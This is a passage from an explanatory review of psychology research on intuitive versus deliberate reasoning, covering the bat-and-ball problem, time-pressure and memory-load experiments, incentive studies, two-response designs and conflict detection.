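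The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, reports that rates of "correct-but-unreflective" answers in his group's think-aloud research ranged from around 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. This is surprising because Stupple and colleagues found that right answers took longest, compared with the lure, on that same problem.

The two findings are compatible if "unreflective" means never reconsidering an answer. Someone who goes straight to the equation is unreflective in that sense, but holding *x* in mind while working out the bat's price is deliberate thinking by Evans and Stanovich's definition. Byrd leaves open whether people who gave correct but unreflective answers were solving the equation or using some shortcut. If most were solving the equation, the results count against the idea that people first think of the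 lure and then correct it, but they do not show that intuition produced the right answer.

Byrd adds that Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick are not convinced that most right answers are intuitive. Their 2023 follow-up on the bat-and-ball problem included 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants. Both sides accept that some people answer correctly without reflecting, but they disagree about how many do and how they do it. Experiments that record people's first answers address this more directly.

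In think-aloud studies, a person may consider 10 cents and reject it without saying so, and having to explain oneself may encourage more careful thinking than usual. These studies can still show how thorough people are. In Cokely and Kelley's study of risky choices, as Erceg and colleagues describe it, people with higher CRT or numeracy scores mentioned more considerations while deciding. Those who mentioned more took longer and made more choices that fit the standard rules for decisions under risk. Erceg and colleagues think high scorers may be careful from the start, rather than especially good at resisting a first answer.

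### Whether quick thinkers would gain by slowing down

None of these comparisons can show what would happen if a less reflective person took more time. Suppose everyone who knows how to set up the bat-and-ball equation solves it in 35 seconds, and everyone else answers 10 cents after 19 seconds. Time would then predict accuracy perfectly, but making the second group wait another 16 seconds would produce right answers only if some of them used the time to check their answer and find another way to the solution.

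People who give the lure answer, 10 cents, probably do so for different reasons. Some must be capable of the algebra, since people do much better on the banana-and-bagel problem. Others may have misread the question. In *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Meyer, Spunt and Frederick asked people to recall the problem. Of those who had answered 5 cents, 94 percent remembered it correctly, compared with only 61 percent of those who had answered 10 cents. Someone who thinks the bat costs $1.00 won't find the error by checking 10 cents unless they reread the question.

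Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, examined 14,053 online workers who took the CRT up to 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 right answers per exposure, or about one for every 40 exposures. The whole gain came from a minority who kept spending time on the problems. That fits the view that thinking longer helps, but those people chose to keep thinking, perhaps because they were able to make progress. Researchers would have to choose at random who spends more time to find out whether the others would have gained too. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (2020) also calls for experiments before anyone advises laypeople to change how they think.

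## Experiments that hurry people or slow them down

Experimenters can randomly choose who has to hurry, so that the groups do not differ systematically in ability. In the early experiments, researchers gave people less time or occupied part of their working memory to see whether they gave the intuitive wrong answer more often.

### Deadlines and memory loads

In 2005 Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes had people judge valid and invalid syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Some participants had to answer within 10 seconds. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) report in *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* that the deadline led to fewer logical answers and more belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. But Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 study by Evans, Simon Handley and Alison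 Bacon in which having less time did not increase belief bias.

In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys restricted working memory instead of time. He had 308 psychology students in Leuven judge eight syllogisms. Four were conflict problems, such as "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk", which is valid but hard to believe. The other four were no-conflict problems, such as an argument that hamburgers are fruits because both can be eaten, which is neither valid nor believable. Before each syllogism, two groups saw dots in a nine-square grid for 0.85 seconds and had to remember their positions until they had answered. One group saw four scattered dots, and the other saw an easy row of three. A third group had nothing to remember.

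The dots did not affect accuracy on the no-conflict syllogisms, but accuracy on the conflict syllogisms fell as the patterns got harder. De Neys had also measured how many words each student could remember while doing simple sums. The hard pattern lowered accuracy by 13 percent among the third of students with the best memories, 16 percent in the middle third and 22 percent in the third with the worst. The differences between these groups may be due to chance, but the drop among students with the worst memories suggests that they did not rely on intuition alone. If they had, the extra task should not have affected them.

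De Neys argues that the load did not simply stop students from understanding the syllogisms, because then they would have done worse on the no-conflict ones too. But a student who had lost track of the premises could still correctly reject "hamburgers are fruits" because it is obviously false. Right answers to the conflict syllogisms did depend on working memory, but students may have needed it to override the answer their beliefs suggested or just to keep the premises in mind.

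A memory load can sharply reduce correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem. Li and colleagues report that in a 2016 study by Johnson and colleagues, 21.6 percent of people answered correctly with no load, 15.9 percent with a light one, and only 3.3 percent under the two heaviest. This drop makes it hard to see how most right answers to the problem could be intuitive. The corrective view predicts the drop, but we would also expect it if people went straight to the equation, since that takes working memory too.

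Deadlines are a cruder method because they cut reading time as well as thinking time. Before setting their own deadline, Li and colleagues measured how long students took to read a variant of the bat-and-ball problem. Students took 5.2 seconds on average to read the opening statements alone, yet some experimenters allow only 5 seconds for the whole problem.

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, tested 5-second and 10-second deadlines in an online experiment with 3,667 British adults. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions: the three CRT problems, a syllogism and a version of the Linda problem. They met the 10-second limit only 63 percent of the time and the 5-second limit 30 percent. Both deadlines led people to choose the lure more often, but also to choose more wrong answers that were not lures, such as 20 minutes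 for the widget problem. Twenty minutes is not a tempting answer, so people who chose it had probably misread the question or guessed. Memory loads increased only the lure answers. Some of the extra errors people make under a deadline are therefore due to carelessness and have little to do with losing the chance to correct an intuition.

Deadlines also create a problem when researchers decide whose answers to count. When people have to hurry, they accept more explanations that give natural things a purpose, such as that rain falls so that plants can grow. Psychologists had taken this as a sign of hidden beliefs. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* reports two large online studies in which the usual rules for excluding participants left different sorts of people in the hurried and unhurried groups, so random assignment no longer protected the comparison.

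### Why a slow group is not enough

An experiment that compares hurried people with slowed-down people also needs a control group that works at its own pace, to show which condition changed performance. Suppose 50 percent of the hurried group and 60 percent of the slowed-down group solve a problem. If 60 percent of the control group solve it, hurrying caused the whole difference and slowing down had no effect. If 50 percent do, the reverse is true.

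M. Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll tested their instructions on the bat-and-ball problem in a pilot for *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*. Of the 83 people told to reflect, 29 (35 percent) answered correctly, compared with 23 of the 106 (22 percent) told to give the first answer that came to mind. The pilot can't show that reflection helped, because it had no control group and hurrying could account for the whole difference.

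Some psychologists had wrongly concluded from a similar comparison that people make better decisions when distracted than when they deliberate. According to Lawson and colleagues, John Payne and colleagues showed in 2008 that the experiments had made the deliberating group think for an unnaturally long time. The distracted group did no better than people who took as long as they liked.

When Lawson and colleagues reviewed earlier work, they found no study that compared slowed-down people with a control group. In the closest experiments, researchers told people to think logically, which improved their scores on logic problems. Thompson (2018) notes that in one of these experiments, by Evans and others (2010), only people with high cognitive capacity improved. Telling people to think logically slows them down, but it also informs them that the believability of a conclusion doesn't count, which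 some may not have realised.

### A large experiment with a control group

For their main experiment, Lawson and colleagues recruited 1,706 people in the United States through Amazon's marketplace for online work. The participants answered twelve questions, two for each of six biases. Three of these were errors on Linda problems, base-rate problems and choices like the one between the trays of marbles. The others were:

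- **Probability matching:** spreading guesses in proportion to how often each outcome occurs, when always guessing the likeliest outcome would be right more often.
- **Default bias:** favouring inaction even when acting is safer.
- **Cell A bias:** judging whether two things go together by looking mainly at the cases where both occur.

Lawson and colleagues randomly assigned people to different instructions. They told the slow group that it was "really crucial" to answer only after reflecting deeply, and the fast group to give the very first answer that came to mind. They asked the control group for its best answers and let it take as long as it wanted. Another group could win 50 cents if it got a randomly chosen question right. (The remaining 235 people answered every question twice.)

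| Group | People | Typical time per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Control | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Bonus | 248 | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Slow | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

The fast group scored 6.7 percentage points below the control group. The difference was far too large to explain by chance, and it appeared in every version of the analysis.

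The slow group scored 2.7 points above the control group, but the evidence for this gain is weak. Lawson and colleagues first analysed it in five ways, which differed in the other test scores they allowed for. The gain was statistically significant in only one analysis, and barely (p = 0.049). It was no longer significant when they then allowed for rule knowledge, because the slow group happened to start out knowing slightly more of the rules.

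Slowing down may still help. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95 percent range for its effect from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. A gain of 6 points would be nearly as large as the harm from hurrying.

The experiment relied on instructions and set no deadline or minimum wait. People in the fast group spent 25 seconds per question, which gave them time to deliberate, and some probably did. The slow group spent only 8 seconds longer than the control group. Answering fast is also easier than reflecting deeply, so people may have followed the fast instruction more faithfully. Lawson and colleagues checked this by excluding people whose response times or own reports suggested they had not complied, and hurrying still did more harm than slowing down did good. They add that people who ignore an instruction to reflect in an experiment will probably ignore it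 at work too.

Knowing the rules mattered much more than any of the instructions. At least a day before the main questions, participants answered two easy questions about each of the six rules. In one, they ranked how likely it was that Sally's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that it had Bluetooth speakers and was green. This tests the same rule as the Linda problem, but without a misleading description. In the control group, people who got both easy questions about a rule wrong solved 26.5 percent of the harder problems that needed it, compared with 68.5 percent for people who got both right.

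Lawson and colleagues did not randomly assign who knew the rules, so general ability could explain some of this gap. But general ability should help equally with questions about any rule, and knowing the matching rule predicted success better than knowing the others did. For questions about the other five rules, the corresponding figures were 35.6 and 66.3 percent.

Slowing down should most help people who know the rule, because they can use the extra time to apply it, but the experiment showed no sign of this. Hurrying seemed to do more harm to people who knew the rule, which makes sense if they had more to lose, but the difference was not statistically significant in most of the analyses. People in the control group may already have been taking about as much time as they could use. Lawson and colleagues suggest that a prompt to slow down could help more where people normally decide in a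 split second, such as on social media.

### Paying people to think harder

Paying people for right answers is another way to get them to spend more time. Laboratory payments are usually small, but people might think much harder if a month's income depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi in *Cognitive Biases* (2023). Each student first answered two questions with no bonus at stake, then two questions of another kind for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income. The researchers randomly chose which sessions offered it. The laboratory had a strict rule against deceiving participants, so the students had good reason to believe the offer.

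Three of the four kinds of task were a pair of CRT problems, the Wason card task, and problems involving base rates. In one base-rate problem, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 have cancer and test positive, and about 95 test positive without having it. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or roughly 8 percent, but most people guess far higher.

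Enke and colleagues used two versions each of the card and base-rate tasks, one abstract and one easier to grasp. In the easier card task, people checked whether anyone in a bar was drinking under age. The easier base-rate problems gave numbers of people instead of percentages and included a diagram.

| Task | Time, small bonus | Time, large bonus | Right, small bonus | Right, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
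| CRT problems | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, easier | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, easier | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

The large bonus made people take about 40 percent longer across all the tasks, but only the improvement on the CRT was statistically significant. The small bonus did not change response times. Without a bonus, people got 34 percent of CRT answers right.

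The fourth kind of task measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The students generated a number close to either 20 or 80 from their phone number and year of birth. They then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Those with the high number gave estimates about 30 points higher, and the large bonus did not reduce this difference.

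These null results are most convincing for the abstract tasks, where the experiment was precise enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. On the easier versions, it could not rule out gains of 14 points on the card task and 18 on the base-rate problems, so it may have missed real improvements there.

The CRT result also calls for some caution, because with six tasks the chance that at least one would reach the 5 percent threshold by luck alone is about a quarter (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). But the nature of the problems also gives reason to expect this result. People who doubt that the ball costs 10 cents can disprove it by subtraction, whereas people who doubt their answer to the cancer question can't check it unless they already know how to combine the numbers, and another two minutes won't teach them that. Enke and colleagues conclude that overcoming most of these biases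 depends more on "the right way of looking at the problem" than on effort. Within each bonus level, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about 1 percentage point more accuracy.

Before publishing, Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how people had performed without a bonus and asked them to predict the results with a small and a large bonus. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25 percent with the small bonus and by another 25 percent with the large one. More than half of their forecasts fell outside the margin of error around the actual result, and 90 percent of those misses were too optimistic. They correctly predicted, however, that the biases would survive even the large bonus.

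### Making people wait, rely on reason or explain themselves

Isler and Yilmaz compared deadlines and memory loads with several methods meant to make people more reflective. They put about 200 people in each group and had two control groups, one of which did a neutral writing task first.

| What participants had to do | Average score (out of 5) | Reliably different from control? |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups combined | 2.2 | |
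| Rely on emotion | 1.4 | Yes, lower |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.5 | Yes, lower |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 1.6 | Yes, lower |
| Remember dots in a grid of 9 or 16 squares | 1.9 | Yes, lower |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 2.2 | No |
| Wait at least 20 seconds | 2.3 | No |
| Rely on reason | 2.3 | No |
| Write about a time when careful reasoning paid off | 2.3 | No |
| Earn 20p for each right answer | 2.5 | Yes, higher |
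| Explain each answer in writing | 2.5 | Yes, higher |

The 10-second wait was a weak test, since people in the control groups took about 18 seconds per question anyway. The 20-second wait slowed people down, to a median of 28 seconds, but their scores hardly changed. Somebody who has already settled on 10 cents can wait out the extra time without reconsidering. Isler and Yilmaz think longer delays might work, particularly when a decision provokes a strong emotion that needs time to fade.

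Telling people to rely on emotion lowered scores more than any other method. Telling them to rely on reason did not change scores, presumably because most people answering maths and logic questions already try to reason. The people Isler and Yilmaz told to rely on reason still described themselves as much more reflective than the control groups did, so people's own reports of how carefully they thought are a poor guide to whether an instruction has worked.

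The small payment helped a little, which supports the result from Nairobi, since three of the five questions came from the CRT.

Hard-to-read fonts do not seem to help people solve CRT problems. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more of the problems when the text was difficult to read. The proposed explanation was that the effort of reading makes a problem feel difficult, so people distrust their first answer. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect, and Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues found no benefit when they pooled the attempts in 2015. Isler and Yilmaz left the technique out of their comparison because it had "clearly failed" when others tried to replicate it.

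Asking people to explain their answers comes closest to testing whether explicit steps remove errors. Isler and Yilmaz asked for at least one sentence of reasoning per question. This was the only method that reduced wrong answers other than the lure, so writing an explanation may help people notice that they have misread something. An earlier online experiment with 1,748 people, reported in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020), also found that explaining answers improved scores and that a delay did not. That experiment used a version of the CRT that needs less calculation, and the benefit of explaining was more than twice as large.

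The gain in the later experiment was small for the time it took. People who had to explain their answers spent a median of 389 seconds on the five questions, compared with about 90 in the control groups, and got about 0.3 more of them right. Twelve of the 221 people in that group gave up before the end, compared with 4 of 411 in the control groups. Counting everyone who gave up as scoring zero would shrink the gain by more than a third. Isler and Yilmaz add that other studies of the technique have found no benefit, or even harm.

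## Experiments that record a first answer and a second

Psychologists ask each person the same question twice, first in a hurry and then with unlimited time, to test the corrective view's prediction that people who answer correctly thought of the lure first. Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one does not test this, because it shows only whether time matters on average.

### How a two-response experiment works

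Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook used this design in 2011. They told people to give the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the problem again and let them think for as long as they liked. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports that people spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed their minds, so those who ended up right had mostly been right from the start. But only the instructions stopped people from deliberating before their first answer. Thompson and her colleagues asked people whether their first answer really was the first thing that came to mind, but people may not know which of their thoughts came first.

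Bago and De Neys therefore tried to make early deliberation nearly impossible. They ran four online experiments with 419 people in total. The first relied on instructions, the second added a deadline, the third added a cognitive load, and the fourth used both. Each person solved eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms, half of them conflict problems. With a deadline and a load, a base-rate problem goes like this:

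1. Four dots appear in a nine-square grid for two seconds, and the participant has to remember where they are.
2. The screen says that a study contains clowns and accountants. Two seconds later, it adds that Person L is funny.
3. After another two seconds, the screen says that there are 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and asks which Person L is more likely to be. The participant has three seconds to choose.
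4. The participant rates their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 percent, then picks the dot pattern out of four options.
5. The problem appears again with no time limit, and the participant gives a second answer and a second confidence rating.

(In their fourth experiment, Bago and De Neys made people remember the dots until after the second answer.)

The lure is "clown". Even if every clown is funny, "accountant" is the better answer as long as more than 1 in 199 accountants is funny.

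Bago and De Neys chose a three-second limit because 52 other people, who only had to read the problems and click on something, took an average of 2.9 seconds for base-rate problems and 2.6 for syllogisms. Earlier researchers had used longer problems and needed a 12-second limit, which leaves plenty of time to think. Bago and De Neys also discarded trials in which someone missed the deadline or picked the wrong dot pattern, about one in six trials in the fourth experiment.

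### Four patterns of change

With two answers, each right or wrong, there are four possible patterns. These are the results for the conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments:

| First answer | Second answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

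Only the second row counts as correction. To find the share of final right answers that were right from the start, divide the third row by the sum of the second and third:

Base-rate problems: 30.0 / (30.0 + 10.1) = 74.8%

Syllogisms: 42.3 / (42.3 + 6.0) = 87.6%

Psychologists call this share the non-correction rate. If sound answers came from overriding the lure, it should be close to zero.

The non-correction rate can be high even when most people answer wrongly. If 4 people in 100 are right at once, 1 corrects a wrong answer and 95 stay wrong, the rate is 80 percent, because 4 of the 5 who end up right were right at first. In these experiments, most often people gave the lure twice, as the corrective view predicts for people who never override their intuition. However, few of the people who ended up right had started out wrong, which is unexpected on that view.

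The table also shows how much people's accuracy improved when they had unlimited time to think again. On the base-rate problems, they corrected about 15 percent of their wrong first answers (10.1 out of 66.8) and changed about 10 percent of their right ones to wrong ones (3.2 out of 33.2). Because wrong first answers were twice as common as right ones, accuracy still rose, from 33 to 40 percent. On the syllogisms, they corrected 11 percent of their wrong answers and changed 8 percent of their right ones to wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 46 to 48 percent.

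If correct first answers had depended on hidden deliberation, the deadline and the load should have made them rarer, but they did not. On the syllogisms, people got 35 percent of conflict problems right both times with instructions alone, and 50 percent with a deadline and a load. The increase is odd, since memorising a dot pattern should not improve reasoning. Bago and De Neys recruited people separately for each experiment, so the groups may have differed. The result is also hard to reconcile with De Neys's 2006 experiment, in which memorising a dot pattern made students worse at conflict syllogisms.

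### Colours, arrows and Moses

Bago and De Neys (2019) applied this design to the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1*. In seven studies, people gave a first answer under time pressure and cognitive load, then a second after deliberating. Many of those whose second answer was correct had already answered correctly the first time. Bago and De Neys conclude that these people used the extra time to verify a correct intuition.

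Researchers have since tried tasks that involve no mathematics or logic. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and name the colour of the ink. Adults read automatically, so a right answer is usually explained by the person suppressing the word. In *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* (2023), people had three quarters of a second to give their first answer while remembering six digits. When the word and the ink differed, 67 percent of first answers were right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four colours. The flanker task, in which people report which way the middle arrow in a row of five is pointing, led to the same conclusion.

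Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used trivia questions with a false detail. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though they know the Ark was Noah's. Participants could choose "two", a wrong number, "don't know", or "this question can't be answered in this form", which is the right choice. Each of the 100 Americans in the first experiment answered 20 questions, half of which contained a false detail. They had five seconds to give their first answer, and had to remember four crosses at the same time.

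| Task | First answers right | Final answers right | Final right answers that were right from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate problems | 33% | 40% | 75% |
| Syllogisms | 46% | 48% | 88% |
| Stroop task | 67% | 93% | 71% |
| Questions with a false detail | 20% | 36% | 46% |

(The last figure is an average of each person's own share, leaving out 21 people who never ended up with a right answer.)

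*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) summarises the field by saying that the vast majority of analytical answers given after rethinking had also been given at the first attempt. This is true of the syllogisms but not of the questions about Moses, where people reached about half of their right answers only on the second try. The benefit of thinking again also varies, from about 2 percentage points on the syllogisms to 25 on the Stroop task. The Stroop gain may not come from deliberation, though, because people took only about a second over their final answers. They may just have needed a longer look at the word.

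### Whether the right first answers are intuitive

A deadline limits deliberation but can't rule it out. In the syllogism task, the two premises appeared one after the other for two seconds each, before the conclusion appeared and the three-second deadline began. A quick participant could have started combining the premises during that time. The base-rate problems gave less opportunity for this, because the numbers appeared only with the question.

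Beucler and colleagues tested this worry by making the limits stricter. In a second experiment, with another 100 people, they cut the deadline from five seconds to four and had people remember five dots in a 16-square grid. Right first answers to the questions with a false detail fell from 20 to 13 percent, while final accuracy hardly changed, at 34 percent. Even if nobody changed a right first answer to a wrong one, at most about 39 percent of the final right answers could have been right from the start, compared with at most 57 percent in the first experiment. People still got 86 percent of the ordinary questions right at the first attempt, so they had time to read and answer. Some of the right first answers in the first experiment may therefore have involved a little deliberation. Alternatively, noticing a wrong name may take closer reading than answering an ordinary question.

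Discarding trials can also distort the results. The Stroop experiment kept only 58 percent of its trials, mainly because people often missed the deadline. If the discarded trials were the ones in which people needed longer to overcome the word, the remaining trials overstate how accurate intuition is. When the researchers put these trials back and made the deliberately harsh assumption that every missed deadline was a wrong first answer, the non-correction rate fell from 71 to 47 percent, so nearly half of the final right answers had still been right from the start.

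Guessing is a bigger concern for the base-rate problems and syllogisms, which offered only two answers. Bago and De Neys reply that if people had been guessing, they would have done just as badly on the no-conflict problems, but people's first answers to those were right about 93 percent of the time for base rates and 77 percent for syllogisms. This shows that not everyone was guessing, though some people may have been.

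The same figures give a rough limit on how many right first answers guessing could explain. If some first answers are coin flips and all the others follow the stereotype or belief, only the coin flips can be wrong on a no-conflict problem, and half of them will be. The 23 percent error rate on no-conflict syllogisms then implies that 46 percent of answers were coin flips. At the same rate of guessing, 23 percent of all first answers to the conflict syllogisms would be right by luck. People got 46 percent right, so guessing could explain up to half of their right first answers. For the base-rate problems, it could explain 7 of the 33 percentage points, or about a fifth.

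Participants also answered more consistently on the base-rate problems. There, 60 percent showed the same pattern of answers on every conflict problem, which would be very unlikely if they were guessing, compared with 35 percent on the syllogisms. The base-rate results are therefore stronger evidence for correct intuitions, even though the syllogisms have the higher non-correction rate.

A first answer can also be right for a shallow reason. In these base-rate problems, choosing the group with the larger number always gives the right answer. A participant could do this without understanding why the numbers matter. The numbers were also the last thing to appear on the screen.

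Omid Ghasemi and colleagues made a similar case about logic in 2022. In their task, people judged whether a conclusion was believable and tried to ignore whether it followed. Earlier studies had found that people do this less well when logic and belief disagree, as if they could not help noticing the logic. Ghasemi and colleagues added arguments that only look valid. This example illustrates the form: "If Anna is in Paris, she is in France. Anna is in France. Therefore, she is in Paris." Apparent validity interfered with people's judgements as much as real validity did, so people may have been responding to a surface pattern that usually accompanies a valid argument.

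This objection weakens the idea that people grasp logic intuitively more than it weakens the case against the corrective view. Someone who picks "accountant" because 995 is a big number still has no wrong answer to correct. But this kind of shortcut will fail when the surface pattern and the rule give different answers, as in the marble problem, where the tray with more red marbles is the wrong choice.

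### How often people solve the bat-and-ball problem at once

The bat-and-ball problem offers fewer shortcuts, so a right first answer to it would be more impressive. Researchers also disagree most sharply about this problem. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Appendix L of Meyer and Frederick's 2023 paper sets out their doubts that most right answers are intuitive.

The memory-load experiment by Johnson and colleagues gives them some support. If its groups were otherwise alike, only about 15 percent of those who could normally solve the problem could still solve it under the heaviest loads, far below the non-correction rates for base-rate problems and syllogisms. Bago and De Neys's conclusion that "many" solvers were right from the start could hold even if the figure is fairly low, but this result is harder to reconcile with a claim about most solvers.

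Some participants may already know the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, which has appeared in bestselling books and thousands of online studies. A person who remembers that the answer is 5 cents will give it immediately, under any cognitive load, without reasoning or insight. Researchers can ask people whether they have seen the problem before, but must rely on them to remember and admit it.

Even so, the corrective view fails as a general account of right answers. In both the two-response and think-aloud studies, a substantial share of successful solvers never settle on the lure. These studies don't establish whether those people had an intuition, already knew the answer or calculated very quickly.

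### Ability and first answers

People who score higher on intelligence tests do better on problems with a tempting wrong answer. The traditional explanation is that their greater working memory helps them resist that answer and work out another. If this were the full explanation, ability would predict who corrects a wrong first answer but not who is right at the start.

In two studies with a deadline and a cognitive load, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, found that cognitive ability correlated 0.44 with giving right first answers and only 0.22 with correcting wrong ones. Squared, these correlations mean that ability goes with about 19 percent of the differences between people in first answers and 5 percent in corrections. Some of this gap could arise because people who are usually right at first have few errors left to correct. Even so, the 0.44 correlation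 is hard to explain if able people are merely better at overriding wrong first answers.

Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), reached a similar conclusion without asking for a second answer. They showed 112 students 64 arguments, each with the word LOGIC or BELIEF in red to indicate how to judge the conclusion. One argument was "All cannons are pooblings. No pooblings are weapons. Therefore, some cannons are weapons." Its conclusion is believable, because cannons are weapons, but it does not follow from the premises.

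If beliefs come to mind first and logic only after effort, everyone should find it easy to follow the BELIEF instruction. When belief and logic disagreed, the less able students did find belief easier. The more able students found logic easier, so the logic apparently interfered even when they were supposed to ignore it. A second experiment, with 224 people and base-rate problems, produced the same pattern whether or not people had to meet a strict deadline. Being better at following instructions cannot explain this pattern, because the more able students would then have done equally well under both instructions.

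These arguments were fairly simple. Thompson and colleagues cite other work in which the pattern reversed as the problems got harder, so that beliefs disrupted judgements of logic more than logic disrupted judgements of belief. People who have good intuitions about easy syllogisms may therefore not have them about hard ones.

Practice is the most obvious source of such intuitions. An adult who has compared proportions for years may no longer need to think about them. Raoelison, Boissin and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *From slow to fast logic* by comparing seventh graders with twelfth graders. In a newer study, Laura Charbit and colleagues also measured cognitive ability. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, reports that they tested more than 300 French pupils, about half of them around 12 years old and half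 around 17. The pupils answered base-rate problems like the one about clowns, and had to give their first answer within three seconds while remembering a grid.

The older pupils were right more often than the younger ones on their first answer, and they improved when they had time to think. The younger pupils did about equally badly on both answers. In the older group, ability predicted who corrected a wrong first answer but was not strongly linked to getting the first answer right. In the younger group, it predicted neither.

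Together with the adult results, this suggests a sequence. Twelve-year-olds mostly don't use the rule however long they have, able 17-year-olds can use it if they stop to think, and able adults often no longer need to stop. On this account, the corrective view describes a stage of learning quite well, and many of adults' correct intuitions come from deliberation they did years earlier. However, Charbit and colleagues compared different pupils at each age rather than following the same ones as they grew up, and the adult figures come from separate studies. They also tried the bat-and-ball problem, but too few pupils in either group could solve it to analyse the results.

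### Whether people sense their own errors

Most people who gave the lure first also gave it second, possibly because they noticed no reason to reconsider. Kahneman's lax monitor would explain that. Yet many studies have found signs that people who get the problem wrong still detect a conflict. Bago and De Neys mention slower answers, lower confidence and more activity in brain regions that researchers associate with detecting conflict.

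These signs of noticing an error persisted under a deadline and a cognitive load in the experiment on Moses and similar questions, which suggests that noticing an error doesn't require deliberation. People who gave a wrong first answer to a question with a false detail were 72 percent confident on average, compared with 90 percent for right answers to ordinary questions. Something about the question had bothered them, although they still thought they were probably right.

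But when Beucler and colleagues looked at confidence separately for each pattern of change, they found that people who went on to correct their answer had by far the greatest doubts. Those who gave the wrong answer twice were only a little less confident than people answering ordinary questions, so they had little warning of their error. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Beucler and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers. They also found that the more often a question fooled people, the more confident people were in their wrong answers to it.

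Some researchers doubt that there is much of a warning. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes two main criticisms. One is that conflict problems may differ from their no-conflict versions in content or format as well as in conflict. In the bat-and-ball problem, "$1.00 more than the ball" is more complicated than "$1.00", and people could be less confident simply because the sentence is harder. Bago and De Neys avoided this in their base-rate problems by swapping the two numbers, so that the same problem about clowns and accountants contained a conflict for half the participants and no conflict for the others.

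The other criticism is that people may give the lure because they misunderstood the problem. In a 2017 eye-tracking study, André Mata and colleagues found that people who answered correctly paid more attention to the conflicting part of the problem than those who answered wrongly, and were better at telling conflict versions from no-conflict ones. This fits the finding that people who answered 10 cents often misremembered the bat-and-ball problem. If someone reads that the bat costs $1.00, 10 cents is the correct answer to the problem as they understood it, so they have no conflict to detect.

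Eoin Travers, Jonathan Rolison and Aidan Feeney published another negative result in 2016. They recorded people's mouse movements as they chose between answers to CRT problems. People who eventually chose the right answer first moved towards the lure, as the corrective view predicts. People who chose the lure showed no sign of being drawn towards the right answer. This is evidence against both the two-response results and conflict detection, at least for problems like the bat and ball. But although moving towards 10 cents shows that the lure was attractive, the person may have been considering 5 cents at the same time.

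The disagreement may arise partly because studies average across participants. If some of the people who give the tempting wrong answer feel doubt and the rest feel none, whether a study finds conflict detection will depend on its problems and participants.

### The feeling of rightness

Thompson and her colleagues have a theory of what makes people think again. *INSTINCT VS REASON* explains that, in this theory, an intuition consists of an answer and a sense of how right that answer is. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define this "feeling of rightness" as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. They distinguish it from a feeling of error, the sense that something has gone wrong, and from final confidence, a person's estimate of how likely their last answer is to be correct. A strong feeling of rightness lets people stop, and a weak one prompts them to keep thinking.

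The two-response data fit this well. Bago and De Neys found that people who changed their answer in either direction had been less confident in the first one and spent longer on the second. The same was true of changed answers in the experiment with Moses. Confidence is therefore a good indicator of which answers people will reconsider, though doubt may not cause the extra thinking, since a confusing question could make people both doubtful and slow.

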